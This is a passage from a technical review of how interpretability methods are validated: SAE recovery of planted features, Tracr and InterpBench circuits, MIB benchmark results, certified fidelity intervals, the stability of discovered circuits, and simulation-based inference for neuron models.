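Giving a sparse autoencoder (SAE) the right dictionary size does not guarantee that it will recover the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) plants 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trains SAEs with 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data, so at least in that version, the activations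 contained enough information to recover them.

These data are much more crowded than those of SynthSAEBench, with one active feature for every five dimensions rather than every 23. That may be why Matryoshka SAEs, the best design in one test, recovered almost nothing in the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that fails on data built to fit its assumptions is unlikely to work on a real language model. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on how closely the planted data resemble real activations, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap and correlate. Real networks may also contain structure that nobody has thought to plant. If some features lie along circles, as months seem to, then success at recovering straight directions wouldn't carry over to them.

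Measurements on real models can't easily separate a wrong assumption from poor training. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model that doesn't assume sparsity or linear features. They measured the distance between the distribution of its samples and that of real activations from a Llama model with one billion parameters. Fresh real activations score 0.22 on this measure. The generative model's samples scored between 0.53 and 0.68, depending on the model's size. SAE reconstructions scored 1.99, even though the SAE started from real activations and the generative model started from noise. Real activations may not be sparse sums, but SAEs also fall short in the planted tests, where the data does consist of sparse sums.

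Planted features can also help researchers check the scores they use on language models, where the true features are unknown. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and tests whether the usual scores, such as how well single latents work as probes, correlate with how well the SAEs recover the planted features.

### Other seeds and other sizes

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights can learn different features. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which individual features were unstable across separately trained SAEs, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. This looks like recovery in the weak sense, up to a linear mixture. A claim about a subspace could then hold after retraining even if a claim about an individual feature does not. In SynthSAEBench, most designs'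 scores hardly varied across five seeds, but this doesn't show that the features were stable, because two SAEs can recover the same number of features without recovering the same ones.

The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary, which the researcher chooses. A small SAE may learn one latent for dogs, while a larger one may learn a latent for each common breed and none for dogs in general. This is called feature splitting, and neither set of features is clearly wrong. Hu and colleagues, citing Leask and colleagues (2025), conclude that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. It is therefore risky to treat one trained SAE as a list of what a model represents, especially since SAEs also find interpretable-looking features in random transformers.

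In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found it difficult to distinguish features on similar themes in public SAEs for Llama 3.1. They point out that nothing in an SAE limits how similar two features may be. Without a known answer, it is hard to say whether such an SAE has split one feature or correctly found several.

### Programs compiled into weights

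Researchers can plant a mechanism instead of a set of features by writing a program and converting it into a network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that does this for transformers. It takes programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that treats every token separately becomes an MLP, and one that gathers information from other tokens becomes an attention head.

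One of their examples computes, at each token, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". On the input "xacx" it goes through these values:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this token "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction of "x" so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the compiled network, an MLP writes the first row into the residual stream, and an attention head in the next layer averages it over the tokens up to the current one. The compiler lists the program's operations and works out every value each can take. It translates each operation into an MLP or attention head from a library of hand-made parts, arranges these in layers so that each comes after those it depends on, and fills in the weights. Every variable gets its own subspace, orthogonal to all the others. Of the 14 dimensions in this example's residual stream, 12 hold the input and the other two each hold one row of the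 table.

A longer example sorts a list of distinct numbers. One attention head and an MLP count how many numbers are smaller than the current one, which gives its position in the sorted list. A second attention head then moves each number to its position. Researchers can check a proposed sorting mechanism against the source code.

Compiled networks are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features overlap, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench*. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to turn compiled weights back into programs, but they list the difference between these weights and the dense weights of trained networks as an obstacle to practical use. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer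 dimensions, which made less important features overlap. Gupta and colleagues object that this leaves the network's structure unchanged, including components that are entirely zero.

### Circuits trained into a network

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers that were trained by gradient descent but have a known circuit, the set of components and connections that performs the task. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program. The last uses a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification.

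The training builds on an earlier method, interchange intervention training. The researchers choose an attention head or MLP to hold each variable of the algorithm. During training, they swap that component's activations between inputs and penalise the network when its output differs from the algorithm's prediction. This reverses DAS by adjusting the network to fit a fixed alignment.

The earlier method swaps only the components inside the circuit, so the rest of the network can still affect the output. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2, and the network adds together three components with the values 3x + 2, x and −x. Swapping the first component always gives the predicted output, because the other two cancel. But if x is 1 and we replace only the second component with its value for x = 4, the output changes from 5 to 8, even though that component is supposedly outside the circuit. Gupta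 and colleagues add a term that swaps these outside components as well and penalises any change in the output. Such components often had large effects in the networks they trained without this term, but small effects in the networks they trained with it.

Gupta and colleagues trained 16 of these networks for their main comparison until every swap on the validation data gave the right result. In the example they plotted, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network. But components outside the circuit did affect the output when they were set to zero, instead of to their average or to their value on another input. Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it produces unnatural states, but Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely true.

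Five discovery methods were tested on the 16 networks. ACDC tries removing connections and restores those whose removal noticeably changes the output. Subnetwork probing learns which parts to keep by gradient descent, and was tested in two versions, one that selects whole components and one that selects single connections. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. A slower version, with integrated gradients, averages the gradients over several intermediate points. Each method was scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Random ranking would score 0.5.

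ACDC did significantly better than subnetwork probing on whole components (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison on circuits traced by hand found little difference. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly. ACDC and attribution with integrated gradients did not differ significantly. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that the two are equally good, but with 16 networks, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

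The way Gupta and colleagues planted the circuits may have influenced the ranking. Training the networks to perfection left them with very small gradients, which could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst case for discovery methods, since a method that fails on such simple networks won't succeed on large ones. This seems mostly right. Each network runs only one algorithm, so success there is necessary but far from sufficient for trusting a method on a language model. But a method that fails because the planted network has unusually small gradients might still work on a network with larger ones.

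### Planted circuits and real ones

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tested discovery methods on a planted circuit and on ordinary language models. The planted circuit was again one for indirect object identification, built in the style of InterpBench. Nobody knows the true circuits of the language models, so there the researchers measured behaviour. They kept the top-ranked connections, replaced the rest with activations from another input, and computed

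faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the difference in logits between the right answer for this input and the right answer for the other one, and "empty" means that they replaced everything. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the whole model. The average distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes is the circuit-model distance (CMD), for which 0 is the best score. These are results for indirect object identification:

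| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Same, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Same, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
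| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Patching each connection separately measures effects exactly, whereas the attribution methods estimate them. It was the best method on GPT-2 and the worst on the planted circuit, where it did worse than a random ranking. Information flow routes, which measure the similarity between what one component writes and what another reads, showed the opposite pattern. Mueller and colleagues mention that they ran patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and that connections may behave differently in combination.

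Some disagreement between the two columns is unsurprising because they measure different things. A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the one the model uses, as the exhaustive searches of XOR networks showed. Small differences in the planted column also probably mean little, since it comes from a single network and the random ranking scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5. Still, someone choosing a method by its planted score alone might have discarded the best one for GPT-2. Attribution with integrated gradients over inputs performed best overall across the models and tasks.

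### DAS, SAE features and raw neurons

The second part of MIB compares methods for locating causal variables. The researchers know each variable's value on every input, but they didn't build the variable into the model, so a low score may mean that the method failed or that the model doesn't contain the variable.

In the multiple-choice task, a prompt says that a box is brown and asks for its colour, with brown as option D. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option, the fourth, and then looks up its letter. A source prompt has options labelled Q, R, S and T, and its second option is right. Copying the source prompt's position into the model's run on the first prompt should make the model answer B, while copying its answer letter should make the model answer R. If both prompts used the letters A to D, both swaps should produce B, and the test could not distinguish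 the two variables.

The researchers compared DAS with methods that use ready-made units. For these, they trained a mask to choose among raw neurons (single coordinates of the hidden state), principal components or the features of public SAEs. These are the IIAs for Llama-3.1-8B at the best layer:

| Method | Position of the right option | Continent of a city | Country of a city | Carried one in addition |
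|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 91% | 83% | 64% | 65% |
| Raw neurons | 73% | 80% | 59% | 58% |
| Principal components | 74% | 74% | 54% | 56% |
| SAE features | 65% | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Whole hidden state | 68% | 62% | 53% | 45% |

DAS ranks first in every column, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that fits its directions to the variable. The comparison between SAE features and raw neurons is more informative because both use the same kind of mask. SAE features were worse on all four variables. On Gemma-2, the two performed about equally for continents and for the carried one, but raw neurons did much better for positions. This is evidence against using these SAEs as a source of units for variables that people have already named. It is weaker evidence about their use for finding features that nobody has thought of.

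In the questions about cities, half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a swap that does nothing would score about 50%, not far below the 64% that DAS reached for countries. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of a variable for the carried one in Llama and none in Gemma, and suggest that the models may not have it. For Llama, this fits with the circular number features that Feucht and colleagues later found, since adding with those may not require a carry.

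### Later results on the same benchmark

MIB accepts new entries, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used it. To find circuits, one team averaged the rankings of several existing methods. Another resampled the training data and dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples. Both approaches improved on earlier methods in some cases, but the best entry depended on the score used.

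The averaged ranking did best when faithfulness was averaged over circuit sizes. It scored 2.43 for GPT-2 on indirect object identification, compared with 2.30 for the best earlier method. A score of 1 means a perfect match, so these circuits preferred the right answer, on average, more than twice as strongly as the full model did. They are useful for finding components that help with the task, but they don't describe the model faithfully. The report lists no scores for the new methods on the planted circuit, so their gains have so far been shown only for behaviour.

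Only one team submitted a method for causal variables. It extended DAS with non-linear functions during training. The simpler of its two versions raised the best IIA on Llama from 64% to 79% for countries and from 83% to 89% for continents, but did not improve on DAS for the carried 1. The more flexible version did about as well as the simpler one. Arad and colleagues cite the experiments of Sutter and colleagues and ask for more controls on non-linear methods. An obvious control would be to train the same method on a copy of Llama with random weights.

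## Repeated measurements and audits of causal claims

An IIA or faithfulness score is an estimate that depends on which inputs the researcher sampled and on choices such as the metric and the replacement activations. Another researcher testing the same hypothesis on the same network may therefore get a different score.

### How far off a score can be

Suppose 90 of 100 swaps give the output the algorithm predicts. If the swaps are independent, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 84% to 96%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many swaps.

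This interval is valid only for a site chosen in advance, but researchers usually try many layers, token positions and seeds and report the best result. Suppose that 20 sites all have a true IIA of 85% and each is tested on its own 100 swaps. The best site will score about 91% on average, and in about two thirds of such searches its 95% interval will lie entirely above 85%. Testing every site on the same swaps makes their errors more alike, which reduces the upward bias in the best score but doesn't remove it.

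The simplest remedy is to choose the site on one set of swaps and score it on another. A Bonferroni correction can instead divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With 20 sites, each interval then needs 99.75% confidence, so the interval around 91% widens to between 82% and nearly 100%.

With thousands of SAE features, this correction may leave almost none significant. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features reported. It suggests that researchers could then say that at most 10% of their 129 discoveries are false, but the 10% limit applies to the average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so any one list may have a higher share.

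### Intervals that allow repeated looking

Researchers often watch a score as the results come in. If they check an ordinary 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points and stop as soon as it excludes a particular value, they will exclude that value about 19% of the time when it is the true one, instead of 5%. They may also test more swaps like the ones that failed, which changes what the average estimates.

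Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes intervals that remain valid under both practices. The researcher first defines the quantity to estimate:

θ = average of Y(X, I), with inputs X drawn from D and interventions I drawn from Π

Y is a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a successful swap and 0 for a failed one. D and Π are the stated distributions of inputs and interventions, and changing either one changes the claim. If the researcher fixes the number of tests, n, in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

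average ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the permitted error, here 0.05. For 90 successes in 100 swaps, this is ±14 points instead of ±6, because the formula doesn't use an approximation or take advantage of how little the results vary.

So that results can be checked after every test, each sample size n is assigned a share of the permitted error δ, δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These shares sum to δ over infinitely many checks, so with δ = 0.05 the chance that any of the intervals misses θ is at most 5%. This makes the interval anytime-valid but also wider, at ±26 points after 100 tests.

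A second construction gives much narrower intervals. For each candidate value m, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on every result at odds that would be fair if m were the true average:

capital after n tests = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) · … · (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

Each λ sets the size and direction of a bet and may depend only on earlier results. If m is correct, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so we can exclude every m for which the capital reaches 20. For example, with m = 0.5 and every λ fixed at 0.5, each success multiplies the capital by 1.25. Fourteen successes in a row bring it to about 23, which rules out m = 0.5.

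The method weights the results to correct for seeking out failures. Suppose that 10% of the interventions in Π are of a kind that always fails and the rest always succeed, so θ is 90%. If the researcher draws 30% of the tests only from the failing kind and the rest from Π, failures make up 37% of the tests and the plain average is 63%. The method weights each test by its probability under Π divided by its probability under the actual sampling. Each success then has a weight of 0.9/0.63, or about 1.43, and the weighted average is 90%.

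### Certified scores for digits and GPT-2

Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by reducing its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256 or fewer. Each test took two images and swapped each remaining unit between them with probability p, in both the original and the simplified network. Fidelity is the share of tests in which the two networks gave the same answer. These are results for 256 units:

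| Simplification | Fidelity, p = 0.5 | Fidelity, p = 0.1 | Tests to certify 90% at p = 0.1, Hoeffding | Same, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the most variable units | 68.9% | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merge units with learned maps | 55.9% | 98.4% | 1,219 | 93 |
| Keep random units | 52.1% | 95.4% | 3,549 | 249 |

The betting intervals make certification practical, but the difference between the two fidelity columns matters more. Even random units score above 90% with mild swaps, perhaps partly because such swaps seldom change the predicted digit. None of the simplifications comes close to 90% with severe swaps, where the choice of score also matters more. In a separate comparison at p = 0.5, fidelity was 67% when measured by matching answers and 58% when measured by differences in output probabilities.

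The second experiment restored circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. Each circuit's score was the share of the gap between a corrupted prompt and a clean one that it recovered, clipped to between 0 and 1. The 13-head circuit recovered 97.2%, and 357 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 95%. But a circuit with only the three main name-copying heads recovered 96.4%, so a certified score does little to show which of these circuits is the mechanism. Clipping also gives a score of 1 to circuits that overshoot the full model's score, as some in the shared task did.

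Asiaee checked the intervals in 500 simulated evaluations, looking at the results after every ten tests. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of runs, and the Hoeffding intervals contained it in all of them. A sampler that learned from past failures needed more tests than ordinary random sampling. To show that a poor simplification was below 70%, it needed a median of 118 tests instead of 88. To certify a score just above 90%, it needed 3,800 instead of 1,217. These figures are rough because each method had only five runs, but they give little reason to prefer the adaptive sampler.

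A certificate limits the error of the score but doesn't establish whether the interpretation is true. Asiaee describes this as solving estimation but not identification. For example, the non-linear maps that aligned random language models with an IIA of 100% would have received excellent certificates.

### Finding the circuit again

Circuit discovery estimates the effect of every connection and keeps the strongest, so small errors in the estimates can change which connections are kept. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much these estimates vary on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Even with exact patching on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a typical connection's effect across inputs was about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a faster approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded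 the mean.

They then repeated the whole discovery procedure on changed data and measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
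|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same dataset with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| Drawing new datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections. Resampling reduces the overlap more than new data does, probably because a resampled dataset contains many duplicates and leaves out over a third of the original examples. The paraphrasing figures cover only two of the three tasks, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

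Changing the method could alter the circuit more than changing the data did. On a task where Llama had to name a year later than a given one, two settings of the same method gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared three connections (an index of 0.086). Their errors were almost identical, at 19% and 20%. On indirect object identification, the circuits overlapped just as little, but most of them disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs, and circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour would be expected to differ from one another. When the researchers corrupted prompts with random noise, the circuit also depended on the strength of the noise.

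Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They acknowledge that the index counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by connections that vary between resamples.

### Does a different circuit mean a different mechanism?

Such a core seems to exist in at least one task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that had to continue a sequence they had already seen. The circuits differed depending on whether the tokens were common or rare in the training data. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. As a control, they trained small transformers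 to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected a difference in those models. They conclude that circuit discovery samples from many interchangeable circuits, and recommend keeping only the connections that most runs select.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varies the analysis instead of the inputs and reaches a less reassuring conclusion. Mahale tried all 15,840 combinations of seven analysis choices, including the metric and the replacement activations, for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Every option came from published software, and 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement of the kind that the EU's AI Act might require in a system's technical documentation. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the next (28%)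 to a few components in late layers. Two randomly chosen statements differed 73% of the time, and fixing the metric, the most influential choice, only lowered this to 59%.

Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. The median pair had a Jaccard index of 0.04, but even a 10-connection circuit contained entirely within a 10,000-connection circuit would have an index of only 0.001 with it. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and considered only which layers they implicated, the statements still differed for 27% of pairs. The figure for random circuits was 38%, so discovered circuits agree more often than random ones, though perhaps not often enough for two auditors to reach the same conclusion.

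The circuits also behaved differently, with agreement barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement), so they cannot all be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. The two studies may still be compatible, because Makou and colleagues used one discovery method throughout, while some of the many combinations in the other study may select poor circuits. Each result covers only one or two simple tasks.

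Other studies have found ways to make circuits more repeatable. In vision models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that overlap between runs rose steadily as the number of images grew from 8 to 128. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a discovery method that is more stable under resampling, and recommends analysing each prompt template separately because different templates activate different circuits. The method in *Certified Circuits* (2026) leaves borderline components undecided and reaches a mean overlap of 0.97 between random seeds.

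A repeatable circuit can still be wrong or incomplete. *CircuitKIT* (2026) selected whole components instead of connections and found circuits that overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92 across three seeds. All twelve circuits scored at least 0.91 under patching, but their scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 when the researchers kept only the circuit and set everything else to zero.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

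Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three statistical tests:

1. Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other about half the time, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
2. Independence: once the circuit is removed, the rest of the network's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
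3. Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit. Since this tests many connections, the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction.

Two circuits compiled with Tracr passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had traced by hand, the one for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test. The other two, which identify indirect objects and compare years in GPT-2 small, failed all three. About half the connections in the year circuit could be removed without making it less faithful. Both GPT-2 circuits still did better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

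The null hypothesis in these tests is that the circuit is perfect, so a circuit passes unless the test detects a flaw. A small sample therefore makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their first two tests miss a real flaw.

A test against random networks puts the burden of proof on the researcher instead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same method on B randomised copies of the network and computing

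p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 99 copies, p ranges from 0.01 if none matches the real score to 1 if all of them do. A low p-value shows that training produced something the method can detect, but the proposed explanation of it may still be wrong.

### Auditing the assumptions

Inferring a mechanism from a score requires assumptions that more data can't supply, for example that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether papers state these assumptions. In the main audit, one person coded ten deliberately chosen papers, including the original DAS paper and the Alpaca study. None had a section on its identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Eight relied at least partly on a score, such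 as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions the claim required.

Two other people then coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and basic details. They found no section on assumptions in any of them, but an abstract wouldn't normally show whether the paper has one. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa 0.26). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers are unclear, though the coding rules may also be at fault.

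They propose that every paper with a causal claim should do the following:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the results change if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what happens to the conclusions if the assumptions fail.

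The list for GPT-2's indirect object identification circuit would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways, and that the logit difference measures the right behaviour.

Lin and Liu respond to the objection that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the standards of causal science. They reply that researchers who think so can describe their results without causal language. Others may object that formal requirements are premature, but Lin and Liu argue that the interventions already rely on these assumptions, even when nobody states them. They are more concerned that authors will paste in standard paragraphs, and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from filled-in checklists. Disclosure also wouldn't settle which analysis to use. Hu and colleagues argue that every inference about a mechanism depends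 on how researchers measured it, and two auditors could disclose all their assumptions and still attribute the same behaviour to different layers.

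## Inferring latent variables and parameters from simulated data

Causal abstraction tests one proposed mechanism at a time, and several may pass. Simulation-based inference (SBI) returns a posterior, which spreads probability over all the candidate answers. In exchange, it needs a simulator that can turn any candidate answer into data resembling the real recordings. Neural posterior estimation (NPE) has four steps:

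1. Draw many parameter values θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator once with each value to get simulated data x.
3. Train a network q(θ | x) on these pairs. It takes x as input and outputs a probability distribution over θ, and training minimises the average of −log q(θ | x).
4. Give the trained network the real recording. The distribution it outputs is the estimated posterior.

The loss on a pair is small if the network gave high probability to the value of θ that produced the data. Often several values could have produced the same data, and the network can't know which one did. For data x, its average loss is then

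average loss = constant + KL( p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x) )

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from the true posterior p. It is zero only when the two are the same, so the network does best when it outputs the true posterior. With limited simulations and imperfect training, its output only approximates that posterior.

### A posterior worked out by hand

Suppose θ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and the simulator adds noise of variance 1:

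x = θ + noise

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood:

p(θ | x) ∝ exp(−θ²/2) · exp(−(x − θ)²/2) ∝ exp(−(θ − x/2)²)

The posterior is a normal distribution with mean x/2 and variance 1/2. If x is 2, the posterior mean is 1, halfway between the measurement and the prior mean, because the prior and the measurement are equally precise. The 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 2.16.

NPE has to find this answer from simulated pairs alone. Let the network output a normal distribution with mean a·x and variance s². Its average loss is

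½ ln(2πs²) + ((1 − a)² + a²) / (2s²)

which is smallest at a = 1/2 and s² = 1/2, the true posterior. Here is how some other outputs compare:

| Output of the network | Average loss |
|---|---|
| N(x/2, 1/2), the true posterior | 1.07 |
| N(0, 1), the prior | 1.42 |
| N(x, 1), the measurement taken at face value | 1.42 |
| N(x/2, 1/10), the right mean with too little uncertainty | 2.27 |

The overconfident network does worse than one that ignores the data, even though its best guess is always right on average. The loss therefore rewards calibration as well as accuracy, but only on data from the simulator.

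### One network for many recordings

The trained network in this example works for every x because it has learned the rule "halve the measurement". This is called amortisation, because the computationally intensive simulations and training happen once and each new recording then needs only a single pass through the network. An older approach, approximate Bayesian computation, keeps only the simulations that closely match one recording, and hardly any do when the data are high-dimensional.

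The saving in computation can be large. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) ran a million simulations of a flexible potassium channel model with eight parameters, which took about 1,000 processor-hours. Training the network took another 150, after which it could output a posterior in under 10 milliseconds. They applied it to 350 published channel models and simulated new responses from the inferred parameters. For more than 90% of the models, the correlation between the new and original responses was above 0.98. In one poor match they examined, fitting the channel's curves directly did no better, so the mismatch came from the flexible model itself.

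Some versions of SBI give up amortisation to run fewer simulations. They use a first estimate of the posterior for one recording to choose which parameters to simulate next, so the trained network is accurate only for that recording.

A recording may contain thousands of numbers, far more than there are parameters to infer. Researchers can reduce it to a few hand-picked features, such as a firing rate, or train a summary network to do this. The summary network feeds its output to the network that produces the posterior, and both train on the same loss.

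In *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel (2026) compared hand-picked features with a summary network on a chip that imitates neurons with analog circuits. They wanted to infer seven settings of one artificial neuron from its response to a step of current. About 98% of random combinations of these settings gave either no spikes or more than 40, so they first trained a classifier to avoid most of these. Then, using 600,000 examples, they trained one network on 12 hand-picked features and another, with a summary network, on the whole voltage trace.

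In the example Kaiser and colleagues examined most closely, the summary network gave a posterior more tightly concentrated around the true settings than the other posterior. When they ran the chip with settings from each, both reproduced the general pattern of spikes, but only settings from the summary network's posterior came close to reproducing the voltage between spikes. However, they also report signs of bias and miscalibration, and a tighter posterior is better only if its intervals still contain the true value as often as they should. A poor simulator is unlikely to be the reason, because the chip produced both the training data and the test data. The networks may have learned the posterior imperfectly.

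### Flow matching

A network that outputs a mean and a variance can't describe a posterior with two peaks. Flow matching can, because it learns to turn random noise into samples from the posterior. For each training pair, it draws a noise value ε from a normal distribution and a time t between 0 and 1, and computes a point on the straight line between the true parameter and the noise:

θₜ = (1 − t)·θ + t·ε

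The velocity along this line is ε − θ. The network receives θₜ, t and a summary of the data, and training minimises the squared error of its predicted velocity. Lines from many different pairs pass near the same point, so the network learns their average velocity there.

To draw a posterior sample, we start from fresh noise at t = 1 and follow the predicted velocity backwards in small steps to t = 0. In the Gaussian example with x = 2, a perfectly trained network would move noise values of −1, 0 and 1 to 0.29, 1 and 1.71, which are the posterior mean and the points one standard deviation on either side of it. To draw more samples, we repeat the process with new noise.

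### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Gonçalves and colleagues also studied a circuit in the stomatogastric ganglion of a crab that produces a regular three-phase rhythm. Earlier researchers had shown that very different versions of this circuit can produce almost the same activity. The model has three neurons with eight membrane conductances each and seven connections between them, for a total of 31 parameters. The team inferred all 31 from 18 features of a real recording, such as cycle length and the delays between neurons.

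Two samples from the posterior had widely different parameters, yet both reproduced the recorded rhythm. The circuit also kept its rhythm along a path between the two samples, even as its parameters changed substantially. Moving away from this path in the direction where the posterior fell fastest soon destroyed the rhythm.

The recording seemed to barely constrain many of the parameters individually. But when the researchers drew each parameter independently from its own posterior distribution, the resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm. A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose 31 numbers are drawn independently from N(0, 1) and we learn only their sum. The standard deviation of each number shrinks only from 1 to 0.98, but once we know any 30 of them, the sum determines the last one exactly.

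For the same reason, a single best fit or a separate error bar for each parameter would have missed most of what could be learned from the recording. Gonçalves and colleagues fixed all but two parameters at a time and found that the remaining two often had to change together. For example, a larger fast potassium current required a larger hyperpolarisation current in the same neuron. Earlier experiments had found this kind of compensation in two of the neuron types, which is some evidence that the posterior describes the animal and not only the model.

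More recently, Deistler and colleagues repeated the inference with three million simulations. Each network they trained was slightly overconfident on simulated data, but the average of five was well calibrated, so even that many simulations may not be enough for a single network to learn a posterior over 31 parameters.

### Connection probability from ten neurons

Neuroscientists can usually record only a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit. In *Simulation Based Inference of a Simple Neural Network Structure*, Charitat, Geffray and Pouzat (2026) studied what can be inferred about a network of 1,000 neurons from recordings of ten. In their simulator, each possible connection exists with the same probability p, which is the only unknown, and every connection excites the receiving neuron by the same known amount.

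The usual way to estimate the connection probability p is to reconstruct the connections among the recorded neurons from correlated spikes and count them. Ten neurons have only 90 possible connections between them. If p is 0.05, even someone who knew which of the 90 existed would estimate p with a standard error of 0.023, nearly half its value.

Charitat and colleagues used each neuron's firing rate instead. For each of 96 values of p between 0.005 and 0.1, they built 50 random networks and simulated a million time steps, or roughly 15 minutes of activity. This gave the distribution of firing rates at each p. Given ten new spike trains, they chose the value of p that made the observed rates most probable. Their error was about a twentieth of the error from a perfect reconstruction. A recorded neuron receives input from all over the network, so its firing rate depends on far more connections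 than the 90 between recorded neurons.

This method is SBI in a broad sense but not NPE, because it uses simulations to estimate a likelihood and returns one best value of p with a confidence interval instead of a posterior. On networks from the same simulator, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

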